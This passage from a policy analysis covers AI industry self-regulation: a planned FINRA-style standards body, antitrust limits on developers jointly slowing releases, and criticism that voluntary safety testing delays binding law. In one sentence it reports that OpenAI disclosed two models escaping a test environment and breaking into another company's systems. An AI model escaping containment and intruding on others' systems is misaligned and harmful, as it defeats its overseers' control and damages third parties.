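An association's claim that a duty is unworkable is weaker when legislators can point to a developer, such as Anthropic, that is willing to comply. The association can still argue that other members would find compliance harder. Anthropic supported SB 53, which became law, but Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 had already shaped the bill, so nobody can tell whether Anthropic's support was decisive.

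Splits between companies can also stop a proposal. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had sought a joint regulatory framework with the US government. According to *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by The Information, the White House drafted an executive order on a public-private AI regulator, but work on it stalled after the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia publicly objected. Meta and the three companies that wanted a framework all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, so the Forum could hardly have taken a common position on the order even without its policy against lobbying.

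The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that the three companies were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that they hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight.

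The planned name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to 李, its proposed work includes supporting outside tests before release, setting rules for reporting incidents, specifying how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and accrediting auditors. The group had not decided whether the body would test models itself. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to face assessment at first, but could if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry feared that the standards would become a barrier to these competitors, who might have little say in writing them.

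Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the planned authority is modeled on FINRA, the private body that supervises US securities brokers. Most brokers have to join FINRA, it can fine or expel them, and a federal agency oversees its work. An AI body without those features would depend on its members choosing to follow its rules.

Three specialists argued in July, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, that how well a FINRA-style regulator worked would depend on its design. Daws (2026) reported in October, in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, that the director of national intelligence might let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation as part of a new White House task force.

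### May competitors agree to slow down together?

A developer that delays a model for more tests may lose customers to a rival that does not. An agreement among all the leading developers would remove that risk. Interest in such an agreement grew after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems. Fortune (2026) reported on a letter about a possible slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signatories, said they did not want a pause now but wanted to be able to slow down later with support from a third party.

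US antitrust law prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, outright, and judge many others by weighing their effects on competition, a method called the "rule of reason". If three developers agree on a common test for whether a model can help make a biological weapon, but each decides for itself when to release, their agreement resembles ordinary standard-setting. If they instead agree that none will release a new model before June, the legal risk is much greater, because customers lose the benefit of competition among them until then.

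The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts whether existing law could already distinguish genuine safety cooperation from harmful restraints on competition, or whether companies needed an exemption or guidance. It published their answers on 17 November in a written symposium, *AI & Antitrust* (2026). The answers are the experts' own and do not commit the Chamber's members.

Most experts opposed an antitrust exemption but thought guidance would help. Several suggested that the Justice Department use business review letters, in which it tells companies whether it expects to challenge a plan they have described. One expert warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. At least one thought that explicit coordination needed an exemption or guidance.

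Another expert cited *National Society of Professional Engineers*, a 1978 Supreme Court case about an engineers' association that barred its members from competing on price. The association argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. Developers who agreed to delay their models would have to explain how their argument differed. They could distinguish a short delay for a specific test from a general ban on competition, but an open-ended slowdown would look more like the engineers' rule.

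Commentators outside the symposium also disagreed about how much antitrust relief the companies need. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the large developers' request for an exemption a ruse. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Ball considers even information-sharing risky unless the government or a private governance body acts as an intermediary, and Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on information-sharing.

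Antitrust law is therefore a weak excuse for refusing to share test methods or warnings, but a serious obstacle to a private agreement on release dates. Legislation could remove that obstacle by requiring every developer to pass the same test before release. The companies would then not need to agree among themselves, and a court or regulator could enforce the delay. One of the Chamber's experts preferred regulation in advance for a related reason, arguing that the major developers had shown that their incentives do not ensure safety.

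### Does voluntary safety work keep binding rules away?

Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that when companies present a technology as protective, it can also help them avoid or shape regulation. Their main example for safety is model evaluation. Companies promise to add safeguards if a test shows that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. This makes the tests sound rigorous enough for the public to rely on, but the same companies describe the science of testing as too young to support detailed laws.

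Yew and Judge argue that the two claims reinforce each other. More research makes the voluntary promises look credible, while the need for more research remains a reason to postpone legislation. They count the AI Safety Fund among the efforts that give this system legitimacy. They also quote Anthropic's 2024 response to SB 1047, which cited the immaturity of the science as a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". The AI Alliance, an industry coalition, asked for exceptions for open-source models throughout that bill.

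The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, contrasts companies' general support for regulation with much of the industry's fierce opposition to SB 1047, a narrow bill.

Yew and Judge do not argue that the safety work is useless or insincere, and their examples do not show how an evaluation or a research grant changed a particular law. Developers can also reply that a law based on a bad test would do harm, because companies would spend money on passing it and the public would think the models that passed were safe. The immaturity of the science was a fair reason for caution in 2024, but it becomes less persuasive as the Forum publishes detailed reports on how to assess dangerous abilities and use outside assessors, since legislators could require those practices.

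Anthropic's later support for SB 53 is the best evidence against a strong version of the objection, because the company had earlier argued that the science was immature and then backed a binding law. But its support is consistent with a weaker version, since the largest developers had largely accepted SB 53's risk assessments voluntarily, and the law leaves out SB 1047's audits. Voluntary practice can make a law easier to pass but also limit what it requires.

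### Which requests reached binding duties

Anthropic acted alone, so its case shows only what a company can do when associations oppose a bill.

| Who asked, and for what | Result | Legally enforceable? |
|---|---|---|
| TÜV Association: independent checks on high-risk AI | The AI Act requires them for some products, while most stand-alone systems use self-assessment | Partly |
| Anthropic: SB 53 | California law | Yes |
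| ITI and others: put the AI Safety Institute into law | Congress did not pass the law; a renamed body tests models by agreement | No |
| SIIA and safety groups: pass the AI bills that committees had approved | No national AI safety law followed | No |
| Frontier Model Forum: shared information and good practice | Members' voluntary agreement and published guidance | No |
| Google, OpenAI and Anthropic: common standards body | Still in preparation | Not as planned |
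| Deployer Council: warn deployers of incidents | New request | Not yet |

In November 2024, SIIA joined Encode Justice, the Center for AI Policy and other campaign groups in a letter urging Congress to finish its work on bipartisan bills for responsible AI (SIIA, 2024). The letter did not succeed, but an association that signs alongside safety campaigners takes a public position that its members can find hard to reverse.

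The requests that reached binding law came from an association with services to sell and from a developer acting separately from the industry's associations. The law only partly matches the TÜV Association's request, since the Commission had already proposed outside checks for some products. Bodies made up of leading developers have produced guidance, research and information-sharing, which can improve safety but create no duty that an outsider can enforce. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI individually accepted something similar on 29 September 2026, when they signed a White House commitment to independent audits and internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the commitment as part of a self-regulatory approach.

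After the November elections, the technology association Chamber of Progress went beyond self-regulation and called on the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). The association had opposed California's SB 53 a year earlier, and the effect of its request would depend on whether a federal standard added to the state's requirements or replaced them with weaker ones.
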